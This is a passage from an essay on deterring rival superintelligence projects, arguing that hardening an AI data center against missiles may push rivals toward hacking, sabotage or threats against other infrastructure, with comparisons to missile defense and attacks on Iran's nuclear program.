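The rival prefers missiles before the site is hardened and hacking afterward. The cyberattack has so little downside for the rival that it might not wait to learn whether the project is dangerous. At *q* = 0.2, the cyberattack still has a net benefit of 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 − 1 = 5. Hardening could therefore make attacks less violent but more frequent.

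Missile defense has a similar history. Fearon notes that Russian concern about American defenses, and about the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, seems to have contributed to Russia's work on weapons that avoid those defenses. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean underwater, where missile interceptors can't reach it.

Iran's experience is closer to what an AI project might face. While politicians argued about bombing Iran's underground plants, Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, and attackers killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. In April 2021, sabotage cut the power to Natanz's underground halls. Iran blamed Israel for the killings and the power cut. No general war followed at the time, but the attacks did not remove the reasons for one, and Israel killed more scientists when it bombed Iran in 2025.

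The order in which a state fixes its weaknesses therefore affects the kind of conflict it is likely to face. Rivals will probably turn to hackers and insiders if the state protects its sites against missiles first, but missiles may be their only option if it secures its computers and staff first. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that people who favor MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI labs, because a rival that can hack a project has less need to bomb it. Weaker cybersecurity would also make the model easier to steal.

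A rival that can't reach the project by any of these routes could threaten something else, such as the owner's ports, power grid or satellites. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rivals could still make such threats against a buried project. The rival would be threatening to punish the owner rather than disable the project, so the strength of the bunker would no longer matter directly. The United States might doubt that China would attack American ports over a training run, since it could attack Chinese ports in return. But if it ignored the threat and China did attack, protecting the data center would have helped turn a dispute over one project into a much larger war.
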